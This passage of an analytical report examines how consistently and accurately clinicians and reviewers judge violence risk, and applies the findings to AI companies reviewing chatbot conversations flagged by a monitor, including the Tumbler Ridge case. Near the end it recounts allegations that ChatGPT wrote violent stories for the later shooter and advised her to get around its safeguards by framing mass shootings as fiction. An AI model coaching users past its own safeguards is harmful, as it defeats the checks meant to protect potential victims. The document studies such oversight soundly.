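Clinicians with the small values gave the same patients, on average, less than half the probability that the other clinicians did. One patient had an average of 52% on the first scale and 27% on the second. But the order of the patients hardly changed, and the average probabilities on the two scales had a correlation of 0.99. Slovic and Monahan conclude that the clinicians treated the scale as a ranking, in which a higher number meant a more dangerous patient but the number itself meant little.

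An earlier experiment with 191 people, mostly students, showed how raters turn such numbers into labels. About three quarters of those who used the scale in steps of ten had a fairly clean personal cut-off, above which they called nearly every patient dangerous. The cut-off was 30% for some and 90% for others, with a median of 60%. On the scale with small values, the median was 20%. Both medians were about 60% of the way up the printed scale, so people may have responded to the position on the page and ignored the number.

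A company that refers every user whose estimated risk exceeds 20% could therefore change how many users it refers by redesigning the form. The form also limits which estimates reviewers can give. Ines and Tom both put the warehouse novelist's risk at about one in a thousand, but on a scale in steps of ten percentage points, they would have to choose between 0% and 10%, which is a hundred times their estimate.

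Slovic and Monahan suggest remedies but did not test them. Assessors could say how many of 100 similar patients would become violent, or place a new case on a scale next to descriptions of "marker" patients whose positions experts have agreed on. Without these remedies, a company can use the raw numbers to rank cases but should not treat them as probabilities, for example when weighing the expected harm of an attack against that of a needless police visit.

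### Structured professional judgment

In an unstructured assessment, each clinician decides which facts matter. Actuarial tools use a formula to combine a fixed list of factors. Structured professional judgment is a compromise in which the assessor rates listed risk factors and then judges the overall level of risk.

The VERA-2R is a tool of this kind for people whom the authorities suspect or have convicted of terrorism or violent extremism. Duits and Kempes (2023), in *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool*, describe how it works:

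1. The assessor gathers evidence, such as police reports, the court's verdict and a mental health assessment, and preferably interviews the person.
2. The assessor rates 34 indicators as low, moderate or high, using written criteria for each level. The indicators cover beliefs, social context and intention, history and capacity, motivation, and protective factors. A further 11 indicators record whether the person has, for example, a mental disorder or a problematic upbringing.
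3. The assessor gives an overall judgment for each group of main indicators.
4. The assessor weighs all the information and rates the final risk as low, moderate or high. There is no formula, because an indicator that matters a great deal in one case may be irrelevant in another.
5. The assessor describes how violence might come about and plans how to prevent it.

Two trained researchers independently applied the VERA-2R to the files of 30 people convicted of terrorist offences in the Netherlands. Their ICC for the final judgment was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.91). This is far better agreement than Montandon and Harding found, but the study's design raised it. The second researcher knew which source the first had used for each indicator, so the two were less likely to rely on conflicting documents. When a file contained nothing about an indicator, both had to score it as low,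 so missing information counted as agreement.

Some of the indicators are close to what a monitor is meant to detect. The ICC was 0.83 for expressed intention to commit extremist violence and 0.87 for having identified a target, but only 0.53 for planning or preparing an attack. Assessors can find and quote a statement of intention, but they have to judge whether a trip or a purchase was preparation.

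Duits and Kempes also had a researcher rate files twice, at least six months apart. For planning, her two sets of ratings agreed at 0.94. She again knew which sources she had used before, which made it easier to repeat a rating. Even so, the contrast with the 0.53 agreement between assessors suggests that they have stable but different ideas of what counts as planning. Having the same person rate a file again would not reveal this difference, though clearer criteria might reduce it.

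### A high ICC from three easy contrasts

The V-RISK-Y, a much shorter tool for people aged 12 to 18, has 12 items, such as previous violence, threats and lack of empathy, and staff can use it without training. In *Interrater reliability of the violence risk assessment checklist for youth* (Laake, Roaldset and colleagues, 2024), 163 staff at psychiatric and child protection services in Norway and Sweden rated three one-page descriptions of fictional teenagers. The ICC was 0.81 for the total score and 0.97 for the final risk level.

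The near-perfect ICC of 0.97 mostly shows that staff could tell one quiet case from two violent ones. For Jeanette, who seemed depressed, 124 people chose low risk, 12 chose moderate and nobody chose high. For Farhad, who had a history of violence and threats, 115 chose high, 31 chose moderate and one chose low. Two of these raters picked at random would give Farhad the same risk level only about 65% of the time. For a company that acts only on high-risk cases, the choice between moderate and high determines whether it acts.

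The ICC for severe mental health symptoms was 0.01. Between 38% and 44% of staff said yes for each of the three teenagers, and the others spread their answers over "no", "don't know" and "moderate/maybe". The ICC was this low because the raters disagreed and the three cases differed very little on this item, so it does not mean that raters answered at random. Suspiciousness had an ICC of 0.14, perhaps because it is hard to judge from a written summary. Previous violence had an ICC of 0.94. All these estimates are uncertain because there were only three cases, and the interval for the total score runs from 0.47 to 0.96.

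### Agreement in everyday practice

Clinicians at work have less time than researchers who rate tidy files, and the information they work from varies more. Laake and colleagues mention a study of the V-RISK-10, the adult tool behind the V-RISK-Y, in which 25 raters assessed 73 patients in acute psychiatric care. Agreement was good for the total score but only fair for the final risk level, whereas in the study with the three teenagers it was better for the final risk level.

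*Prospective Field Validation of the START:AV* (De Beuf, de Vogel and colleagues, 2021) examined a similar tool in routine use at a Dutch secure care facility for young people. Assessors using the START:AV rate 26 factors as both strengths and vulnerabilities, then judge the risk of eight outcomes, including violence and suicide. Staff responsible for the young people's treatment completed the forms. Research assistants then rated 30 of the same cases from the files alone.

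| Tool | Raters and material | ICC for the final risk judgment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-2R | 2 researchers, 30 court files | 0.81 | 0.64–0.91 |
| V-RISK-Y | 163 staff, 3 fictional cases | 0.97 | 0.71–1.00 |
| START:AV, violence | Treatment staff and research assistants, 30 young people | 0.62 | 0.34–0.80 |
| START:AV, suicide | Same raters and cases | 0.86 | 0.72–0.93 |

The interval for violence is wide enough to include both poor and good agreement. The raters probably disagreed partly because they had different information, since the treatment staff knew the young people and talked to their families and teachers. Assessors using the START:AV guide can also base the risk level on how likely an outcome is, how serious it would be, or both, so two careful assessors may reach different ratings.

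Agreement on the total scores was even lower, at 0.46 for vulnerabilities and 0.29 for strengths. The assessors reached fairly similar conclusions about violence from rather different ratings of the individual factors. One likely explanation is that both groups relied on whether the young person had ever been violent, which was closely associated with the final judgment on violence (0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1). The assessors disagreed even on this apparently factual question, with agreement of only 0.63 on Gwet's coefficient.

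De Beuf and colleagues had expected lower reliability than in research settings because clinicians differ in training, have different information and work under time pressure. They also argue for stricter standards when assessments affect people's lives, so they describe 0.62 as moderate, although it would count as good on the scale that Duits and Kempes use. A company's review team will probably resemble the Dutch treatment staff more than the two researchers with the court files, unless the company gives its reviewers time and material similar to what those researchers had.

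### Experts who lean toward the side that hired them

Training does not stop experts from favouring the side that employs them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts had first been offered a two-day workshop on the relevant tests, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

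Experts scored four real cases on two standard instruments. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them rated the offenders as more dangerous than did those who thought they were working for the defence. All the experts read the same files, so differences between the offenders cannot explain the gap. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the bias was much larger on the more subjective instrument.

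A reviewer at an AI company has only one employer, but that employer's interests can shift. Managers may want more referrals after a missed attack, and fewer after news reports that police visited an innocent novelist. If everyone on the team feels the same pressure, reviewers will still agree with each other even as their judgments all shift. Specific written criteria should limit this effect, since the less subjective instrument showed less bias. The company could also ask outside reviewers to rate a sample of the same cases without telling them what it decided.

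### Clinicians who rate chatbot conversations

AI companies already ask clinicians to review conversations, though usually to judge how well the chatbot responded. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to users in serious mental health situations. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases.

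OpenAI describes this level of agreement as fair reliability but does not report kappa. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if the clinicians rated half of the replies desirable, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if they put 80% in one category.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found much worse agreement in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. After practising together for 90 minutes, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health on eight five-point scales. The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the scales, and was 0.16 for the likelihood of harm and 0.19 for its severity. For all scales together it was 0.27, and averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised it to 0.53. By the formula for averages, it would take 11 such psychiatrists to reach 0.80.

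The psychiatrists were often closer than these figures suggest. A typical rating differed from the three psychiatrists' average by only about half a point. The replies came from four modern chatbots and may have been of similar quality, in which case the ICC would be low even if the raters were quite close. The average deviation was 0.60 points for suicide and 0.46 for ADHD, where it was lowest. That difference is statistically significant but small, although Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was especially high for suicide and self-harm.

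The clearest disagreement was over whether replies stated the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2, while another used 3, 4 and 5. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a high score required the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Adding two points to the stricter scores would not fix this, because giving almost every reply the same score shows little about which replies are better.

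Jafari and colleagues argue that discussion cannot settle such differences, because they reflect defensible clinical philosophies and one expert would have to give theirs up. That may be true of what makes a reply good. But a company can set a rule on whether a chatbot must identify itself as an AI, and psychiatrists who dislike the rule can still apply it.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested a detailed scoring guide. For example, the guide classes failing to remind users that they are talking to an AI as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm. Six clinicians trained with the guide, and three of them rated each of 90 simulated conversations using a form with 30 specific items. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.77, compared with 0.15 for the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues.

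There were other differences besides the guide. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and received feedback after each set of 30 conversations. The replies they rated also varied more in quality. In 27.5% of the disagreements between pairs of these clinicians, one considered the chatbot's behaviour best practice and the other thought it had a high potential for harm.

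Bentley and colleagues also asked the clinicians to judge the user, which is more relevant to dangerous intent. An LLM played each user, with instructions that set the level of suicide risk, from none to immediate. The clinicians' ratings matched the assigned level in 71.6% of cases. Of the 59 mismatched ratings, 53 were too low, though nearly all were off by only one level.

The LLM may have failed to express the level of risk it was told to portray, so this figure is not necessarily a miss rate for clinicians. The instructions also specified how openly the user should talk about suicidal thoughts, and the clinicians' ratings matched that in only 36.5% of cases. Still, a real user can also be at greater risk than their messages suggest, and a reviewer who has only the messages will tend to underestimate that risk. The study concerned suicide, so the error rate could be quite different for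 violence against others, which people may have stronger reasons to hide.

### What is missing from a chat log

Much of the agreement in clinical studies seems to depend on knowing a person's past. Previous violence was among the most reliable items in the V-RISK-Y and was closely tied to the final judgment in the START:AV. In Slovic and Monahan's first experiment, it influenced the students' judgments more than any other fact. A chat log usually contains no criminal record, and the user may mention an old assault, invent one for a story or never bring it up.

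Clinicians can also ask questions and check the answers with relatives, teachers or colleagues. A reviewer reading a finished conversation can do neither. The chatbot could have asked, and the guide that Bentley and colleagues tested gives chatbots credit for asking directly about suicidal thoughts when there are signs of risk. If the chatbot had asked the warehouse novelist whether the remark about nerve was serious, the answer might have helped reviewers more than another hour with the existing text, although the user could have lied.

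Reviewers fill in missing information with their own assumptions. A psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues said that rating a reply meant imagining who would receive it, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Ines and Tom similarly relied on their own assumptions about the warehouse novelist.

Logs do have the advantage of preserving a user's exact words, sometimes over months, and people may tell a chatbot things they would not tell a psychiatrist. The good agreement on expressed intention and identified targets in the VERA-2R study may therefore carry over to conversations in which the user states a plan, but this is less likely when reviewers have to infer a plan from scattered questions. OpenAI acknowledges that signs of harm to others can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation.

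A company that adapts a clinical checklist for chat logs will also have to decide how to score missing information. Duits and Kempes scored it as low risk. Laake and colleagues gave "don't know" one point out of three, more than "no", because research on the adult tool had found that unknowns should count toward risk. Suppose a reviewer cannot answer eight of the twelve V-RISK-Y items from the novelist's conversation. Those items add 8 points out of a possible 36 under Laake and colleagues' rule and none under Duits and Kempes's. Counting unknowns may make sense for a psychiatric patient whose history staff could normally find out. But reviewers would lack the same information about almost every chatbot user, so the extra points would raise nearly everyone's score and do little to identify the dangerous users.

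## Whether predictions of violence came true

Several clinicians can agree that a patient is dangerous and all be wrong. To find out how often they are right, researchers have followed patients after assessment and counted how many became violent. In the early 1980s, the usual finding was that about one in three predictions of violence came true, according to *Clinical Predictions of Dangerousness* by Sepejak, Menzies and colleagues. Later studies with better methods found clinicians only slightly more accurate.

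### Emergency patients followed for six months

Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993), in *The accuracy of predictions of violence to others*, studied patients in the emergency department of a psychiatric hospital. Clinicians had judged 357 of them likely to be violent towards someone in the next six months. The researchers matched these patients with others of the same age, race, sex and admission status, and followed both groups. They counted an incident if the patient laid hands on another person or threatened someone with a weapon.

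Among patients whom clinicians expected to be violent, 53% were, versus 36% in the comparison group. The predictions were therefore somewhat informative, but nearly half of them did not come true, and clinicians had not predicted the violence in the comparison group. If membership of the comparison group counts as a prediction of no violence, the clinicians were right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

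Matching the two groups by age and sex made this a harder test. Young men are violent more often than older women, so a clinician could ordinarily do better than chance by looking only at age and sex. That would not have helped here, so the clinicians must have picked up something about the individual patients. They would probably look a little more accurate in ordinary use, where age and sex would also help.

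Predictions about women were no better than chance. Skeem, Schubert and colleagues (2005), in *Gender and risk assessment accuracy*, describe the problem as underestimating women's potential for violence. Structured tools may not solve it. *Gender sensitive violence risk assessment* tested several tools on women who had left Dutch forensic hospitals and found that the tools predicted violence poorly. However, only 13 of the 71 women with conviction data had a new conviction for violence, too few for a precise estimate. A safety team that calculates one accuracy figure for all users could likewise miss that its judgments about one group are no better than chance.

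Lidz and colleagues found more violence than earlier studies had because they used official records and also interviewed each patient and someone who knew the patient well. Violence enters a criminal record only if somebody calls the police and the police act, and often nobody calls because the victim is a relative. The MacArthur study, which Torrey, Stanley and colleagues discuss, followed 951 people after they left psychiatric hospitals in three American cities. Family members were the targets of 51% of the violent acts and strangers of 14%. A mother may not want to report her son for hitting her but may tell an interviewer about it.

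The MacArthur interviewers also contacted each patient every ten weeks for a year, often enough for people to remember what had happened, and interviewed an informant on the same schedule, according to University of Virginia School of Law's *MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Data*. Definitions matter too, since "laid hands on" includes a shove that few police officers would record. Even serious incidents may not lead to an arrest. In *Violence risk and mental disorders (VIORMED-2)*, an Italian study, the police had arrested only 23% of the violent patients for their violence.

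### Two coders who agreed with each other but not with events

*The Reliability and Validity of Dangerous Behavior Predictions* (Webster, Sepejak and colleagues, 1984) gives perhaps the clearest example of reliable judgments with little validity. Courts in Toronto had sent 217 people, charged with anything from missing a court date to murder, for a brief psychiatric assessment. A psychiatrist interviewed each person with other staff present, while two research assistants trained to use a 23-item rating form watched from behind a one-way mirror. Before anyone discussed the case, the psychiatrist and both assistants rated the person's future dangerousness to others from 1 to 7.

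The coders agreed well, with an ICC of 0.72. One gave slightly higher ratings on average (4.78 versus 4.32), but the two ranked people similarly.

Two years later, the researchers searched prison and court records and the files of five psychiatric hospitals. They found information on 158 of the 217 people, and nine criminology students rated from 1 to 11 how dangerous each person's recorded behaviour had been. The coders' ratings correlated with the students' ratings at 0.23 and 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none, so they accounted for about 5% and 3% of the variation in outcomes. Disagreement between the coders explains little of this weakness, because at an ICC of 0.72 it lowers correlations only slightly.

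Webster and colleagues also grouped the ratings. In the table below, the percentages are calculated from their counts, and "highly dangerous" means an outcome of 6 or more on the students' scale:

| Raters | Highly dangerous later, among those rated 5–7 | Highly dangerous later, among those rated 1–3 | Highly dangerous later, among everyone rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 | 29 of 89 (33%) | 0 of 25 (0%) | 35 of 140 (25%) |
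| Coder 2 | 25 of 73 (34%) | 2 of 32 (6%) | 34 of 152 (22%) |
| Four psychiatrists together | 19 of 80 (24%) | 6 of 24 (25%) | 32 of 143 (22%) |

The coders were fairly good at recognising people who would not do anything very dangerous, but about two thirds of the people they rated as dangerous did nothing highly dangerous that the researchers could find. A quarter of the people the psychiatrists considered least dangerous later did something highly dangerous, about the same share as among those they considered most dangerous.

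The individual psychiatrists' ratings had correlations of −0.01, 0.10, 0.33 and 0.49 with the outcomes. Luck may account for much of the difference, because each psychiatrist rated only 28 to 40 of the people with known outcomes. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.71 for the best psychiatrist and from −0.38 to 0.37 for the worst. A company that ranked its reviewers on a few dozen cases each would also have trouble telling skill from luck.

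In the group's earlier study of 598 people from the same clinic, Sepejak and colleagues found that the correlation between predictions and outcomes was 0.20 for psychiatrists, 0.17 for psychologists, 0.12 for correctional officers, 0.08 for nurses and 0.03 for social workers. The average of the whole team's ratings correlated at only 0.09, though this figure comes from just 113 cases. Averaging doesn't help much if most of the raters are poor at predicting violence. In the 1984 study, the clinicians knew that the researchers would check their predictions, but their correlation was 0.19, practically the same as before.

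### Reasons for the low correlations

Webster and colleagues list twelve reasons for these results. Several of them are reasons to think that the judgments really were poor:

- The interviews were short, and the people in them had good reason to hide anything that made them look dangerous.
- Most were awaiting trial, which is not how they normally lived.
- Police reports may have given clinicians a theory of the case before they met the person.
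- Clinicians had to make a prediction about everyone, even when they had no confidence in it.
- The raters had no shared idea of which events "dangerousness" was supposed to cover, and the students who scored the outcomes may have used a different standard.

The list also includes reasons the judgments may have been more accurate than they look. Much violence never reached the records, two years may have been too short, and judges who read that defendants were dangerous may have sent them to prison, where they had less opportunity to hurt anyone.

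Webster and colleagues give most space to a more general argument. A clinician who meets someone for an hour tends to infer a trait, such as hostility, and predict from it. But whether that person hits anyone next year also depends on circumstances the clinician cannot know, such as a quarrel with a landlord or an evening of heavy drinking. Webster and colleagues suggest that predictions of behaviour from traits may never get past a "sound barrier" at a correlation of about 0.40. They estimate that a professor who predicts final exam results from a mid-term test can expect a correlation of about 0.70 when the students want to show what they know and the results are complete for everyone.

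They also explain how the coders could agree so well. Both coders were new to the work and had learned the same scheme, so they probably came to see the patients similarly, while the psychiatrists kept habits from their earlier training. The coders had also watched the same interviews. If a patient's angry manner led one coder to give a high rating, it would probably lead the other to do the same, whether or not angry people were more likely to be violent later.

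In *Clinical Prediction of Assaultive Behavior Among Male Psychiatric Patients* (Hoptman, Yates and colleagues, 1999), psychiatrists at a maximum-security hospital in New York predicted which of 183 men would hit or hurt someone during their first three months there. They picked 66 men, but only about 36 of them did so. In all, 60 of the 183 men did. The predictions were right for 71% of the patients, compared with 67% if the psychiatrists had predicted that nobody would be violent.

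Black patients made up 57% of the sample and 55% of those who became violent, but 67% of those the psychiatrists predicted would become violent. The psychiatrists also tended to predict violence from men who had trouble following the ward's routine, although this was unrelated to actual assaults. They did not take into account the combination of schizophrenia and substance abuse, which was related to assaults.

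### When a physician and a nurse agree

Agreement between reviewers can still be a sign that their prediction is accurate. McNiel and colleagues had 110 physicians and 44 nurses rate the risk of violence for 478 psychiatric patients. The ratings predicted later violence most accurately when the physicians and nurses agreed about a patient.

One reason judgments may be more accurate when reviewers agree is that separate errors are less likely to coincide. Another is that some patients are easy to judge. Everyone will probably give a high risk rating to a man who arrives threatening to hit the next person who touches him, and they will probably be right. Agreement is then a sign that the case was easy and does not make the judgments more accurate.

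The finding supports giving more weight to a judgment that two people reached separately, and reviewing cases again when they disagree. It does not support pressing reviewers to agree, since a physician who changes a rating to match the nurse's adds no information. It also gives weaker support for trusting agreement between raters who share their training or have seen the monitor's verdict. McNiel and colleagues' result is compatible with Webster and colleagues', since McNiel compares agreed cases with disputed ones, while Webster shows how low overall accuracy can be.

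Agreement between reviewers also adds much less to the probability of danger when violence is rare. In *Correlates of accuracy in the assessment of psychiatric inpatients' risk of violence*, physicians estimated at admission how likely each of 226 patients was to attack someone within a week. They identified 67% of the patients who did and correctly cleared 69% of those who did not. Suppose two reviewers were this accurate at judging chatbot users, made their errors independently, and read conversations from a group in which one user in a thousand was dangerous. If both flagged the same user, the probability that the user was dangerous would rise from 0.1% to about 0.5%, so more than 99% of the users they both flagged would not be dangerous.

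### Formulas and checklists

*Clinical versus actuarial predictions of violence of patients with mental illnesses* (Gardner, Lidz and colleagues, 1996) compared clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical formula. Researchers had followed the patients for six months after a visit to a psychiatric emergency room. The formula raised fewer false alarms than the clinicians and missed fewer violent patients. The violence that the formula and the clinicians correctly predicted was about equally serious.

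A formula that used only a patient's history of violence and one that left this history out were both more accurate than the clinicians. So the formulas' advantage did not depend on one highly predictive fact that the clinicians had ignored. The researchers estimated the formulas' accuracy retrospectively, using data from the same study, which tends to overstate accuracy, but they applied a statistical correction for this.

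Later research also found that tools predicted violent offending better than unstructured judgment. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 studies that compared the two directly, with 45,673 judgments in all, and the result held when the researchers allowed for weaknesses in the studies. The kind of tool seems to matter less. An earlier meta-analysis, summarised in Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta analyses reveal*, found that structured professional judgment and formulas did about equally well.

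The tools are still far from accurate. Researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who became violent had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of people who had left secure hospitals. The four tools with enough good studies had average AUCs between 0.64 and 0.72 for violent reoffending. The highest average came from using only the ten items about a person's history from a longer checklist. The full checklist, which also covers the person's current state and plans for managing the risk, averaged 0.69. The difference is within the margin of error, but the additional clinical work did not clearly improve the prediction. The review rated 49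 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias.

*Predictive accuracy of the Violence Risk Assessment Checklist for Youth* describes a "glass ceiling" that keeps the AUCs of violence risk tools from rising above the 0.70s. By its conversion, an AUC of 0.714 means that violent and non-violent people's scores differ by 0.8 standard deviations, which corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.37. This is close to the "sound barrier" that Webster and colleagues proposed four decades earlier. Predictions over very short periods may be more accurate. In a review cited by *Modifiable risk factors for inpatient violence in psychiatric hospital*, tools for predicting violence on a ward in the next 24 hours outperformed more general ones.

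An AUC does not tell anyone how many flagged people will be violent, because that also depends on the base rate. Weber, Schnyder and colleagues (2025), in *The key role of base rates*, worked this out for four widely used tools. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a formula for violent reoffending, identified 62% of those who reoffended and wrongly flagged 30% of those who did not. The first three rows below use base rates from their study. The last applies the same error rates to a population in which one person in a thousand becomes violent:

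| Base rate of violence | Flagged, per 1,000 people | Flagged and later violent | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% (the sample used to build the tool) | 400 | 192 | 48% |
| 21% (Germany, over six years) | 368 | 130 | 35% |
| 13% (Austria, over four years) | 343 | 80 | 23% |
| 0.1% (hypothetical) | 302 | 0.6 | 0.2% |

The tool distinguishes violent people from nonviolent people equally well in every row. If one person in a thousand is violent, it would flag nearly a third of the population and catch fewer than one violent person per thousand people screened. Nobody has shown that a tool for convicted offenders would work even this well on ordinary chatbot users, most of whom have no history of violence for it to take into account.

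Weber and colleagues conclude that low scores are more useful than high ones. At the Austrian base rate, 92% of the people whom the tool classed as low risk did not reoffend, but that is only five percentage points higher than the 87% for the whole group.

They also advise against taking a tool's stated probabilities literally, because reoffending rates differ between countries and have fallen over time. In *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised*, Wirove, Olver and Haag (2022) studied a newer version of the tool in people whom courts in Alberta had found not criminally responsible for their offences. It ranked them well but substantially overestimated how many would be violent.

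### Violence that nobody recorded

All these accuracy figures depend on how much of the violence researchers could detect. Of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed, 47 measured violence by new offences in official records. If Lidz and colleagues had relied on arrests alone, and the police had arrested 23% of the violent patients, as in the Italian study, only about 12% of the clinicians' predictions of violence would have appeared to come true. The researchers would have recorded violence in about 8% of the other patients.

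The comparison between the two groups is more robust, because the share in the first group is still about one and a half times the share in the second. But the comparison is robust only if researchers are equally likely to discover violence in both groups. If the police keep a closer watch on people whom a clinician has called dangerous, they will record more of those people's violence, and the prediction will seem more accurate than it was.

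Douglas and Ogloff (2003), in *Violence by Psychiatric Patients*, compared three sources on violence: criminal records, readmissions to psychiatric hospitals and readmissions to general hospitals. Each source included incidents that the others lacked, and a risk assessment could look much better or worse depending on which one the researchers used. Estimates were more stable when they combined the sources. In interviews, people may also forget incidents or lie about them. Lidz, Banks and colleagues (2007), in *Violence and mental illness*, examined the usual practice of counting an incident if any source reports it. They found that this gives far too few incidents but about the right number of violent people, which is the number that matters for testing predictions of who will be violent.

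Researchers also have to decide how to treat people they can find no information about. Sepejak and colleagues found none for about a quarter of their sample. They excluded these people instead of counting them as peaceful, because the search covered only one province and five of its roughly twenty psychiatric hospitals. This was cautious, but some of those excluded had probably lived quietly for two years, so the remaining group was more troubled than the clinic's patients as a whole. An AI company has even less information, because it may not know a user's real name and usually hears about violence only if it reaches the news.

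### Violence that someone prevented

A correct prediction of violence can look wrong if someone acts on it and prevents the attack, so measured precision falls as prevention improves. Suppose a company refers 20 users to the police, 10 of whom would otherwise have attacked someone, and the police stop 8 of those. Only 2 of the 20 would go on to attack someone, so a follow-up would show a precision of 10%, even though half the referrals were correct.

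Ogonah and colleagues raise the same problem in hospitals, where staff use risk assessments to decide on supervision and treatment. When a patient rated high-risk does not become violent, it is hard to tell whether the assessment was wrong or the supervision or treatment worked. The MacArthur researchers acknowledged that they might have counted more violence if some patients had not gone back to hospital or jail.

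Correcting for this is difficult without knowing how well the intervention works. In the MacArthur study, patients who attended treatment more often were less violent afterwards, but the researchers point out that people who are unlikely to be violent may also be more likely to attend. Random assignment would separate the two explanations, and a hospital can reasonably randomise an extra course of therapy. But a company could hardly decide at random whether to report a user who seems about to attack a school.

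### Intent without an act, and acts without intent

Even a perfect record of later violence would mainly test judgments of likelihood, not of intent. If someone plans an attack and then loses heart, a reviewer who recognised the dangerous intent was right, but a follow-up study would count a false alarm. The opposite error, counting a miss when there was no intent to detect, may be more common. In the Italian study, 92% of the violent patients' history of violence was impulsive, and an impulsive assault may involve no prior intent.

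Longer follow-up does not solve this. Webster and colleagues expected some of their false positives to become true ones after five years. That would happen even if the raters had chosen people at random, because more people in any group will have been violent after five years than after two. The longer the gap between the assessment and an assault, the weaker the assault is as evidence of what the person wanted on the day of the assessment.

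Suppose the warehouse novelist never goes near the warehouse but punches a stranger outside a bar eighteen months later. In a study like Webster and colleagues', that punch would count in favour of Ines, who thought the user might have dangerous intent, even though it is unrelated to what worried her. If the user had been planning an attack but gave it up after finding another job, the records would show no violence, and Tom, who saw no intent, would appear to have been right.

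## The Tumbler Ridge account and other referrals to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user for breaking its usage policy and decided not to tell the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Nobody disputes these facts, but OpenAI, the press and the victims' lawyers give different accounts of how the company reached its decision. The case is a rare chance to see how a monitor and its reviewers judged someone who later carried out an attack.

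### The decision in June 2025

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence about two weeks after the shooting. According to the letter, an automated system detected the user's account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had violated the policy and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI closed the account for a violation but made no referral because, from what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

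The Wall Street Journal reported a disagreement among staff that the letter doesn't mention, and The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises its reporting. Over several days, the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had described scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some saw them as signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police. The company decided against it. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Van Rootselaar's activity did not meet the standard for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

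On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. When her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

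Victims and their families have sued OpenAI and Altman, and their allegations go further than the Journal's report. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes seven lawsuits from April and thirty more from September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The September complaints also allege that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it. It makes this allegation "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes it but doesn't assert first-hand knowledge.

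OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Kwon also said that the investigators report to him and that politics and public relations played no part. His quoted denial doesn't address whether the investigators recommended a referral. The Journal's report that some staff wanted one fits the plaintiffs' account, but it would fit a divided team equally well.

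### Agreement on the rule, disagreement on the risk

The monitor flagged the account, reviewers agreed that it violated the company's policy, and the company banned the user. A company that measures its monitor by how often reviewers uphold its flags would have counted this case as a success.

It is less clear what anyone concluded about intent. According to one of the April lawsuits, the monitor had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". If that was the wording, the label covers both a user who writes about shootings and one who is preparing a shooting. Reviewers could uphold the flag because the user wrote about shootings and still doubt that the user was preparing one.

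Fiction made this judgment harder, as it did with the warehouse novelist. Court documents allege that ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Van Rootselaar, according to Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter*. The Canadian Press recounts a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT also advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. The stories alone might have reassured a reviewer, but one who had also read that advice would have had good reason to treat the fiction as a disguise. The published accounts don't establish whether ChatGPT gave the advice before the ban or whether the reviewers saw it.

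The dispute the Journal described was mainly about likelihood and disclosure. OpenAI's standard combined the two, because "credible" concerns whether violence will happen and "imminent" concerns how soon the company must expect it before acting. An employee could have thought an attack quite likely within a year and still concluded that the case did not meet the standard. The attack came eight months later. The managers may have applied "imminent" correctly and still made a decision the company came to regret. If so, the fault was in the standard, and more careful reading would not have helped.

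### A new verdict on the same messages

O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since worked with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement to make its criteria more flexible. The company may now judge that a user poses an imminent risk even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Under these criteria, O'Leary writes, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today.

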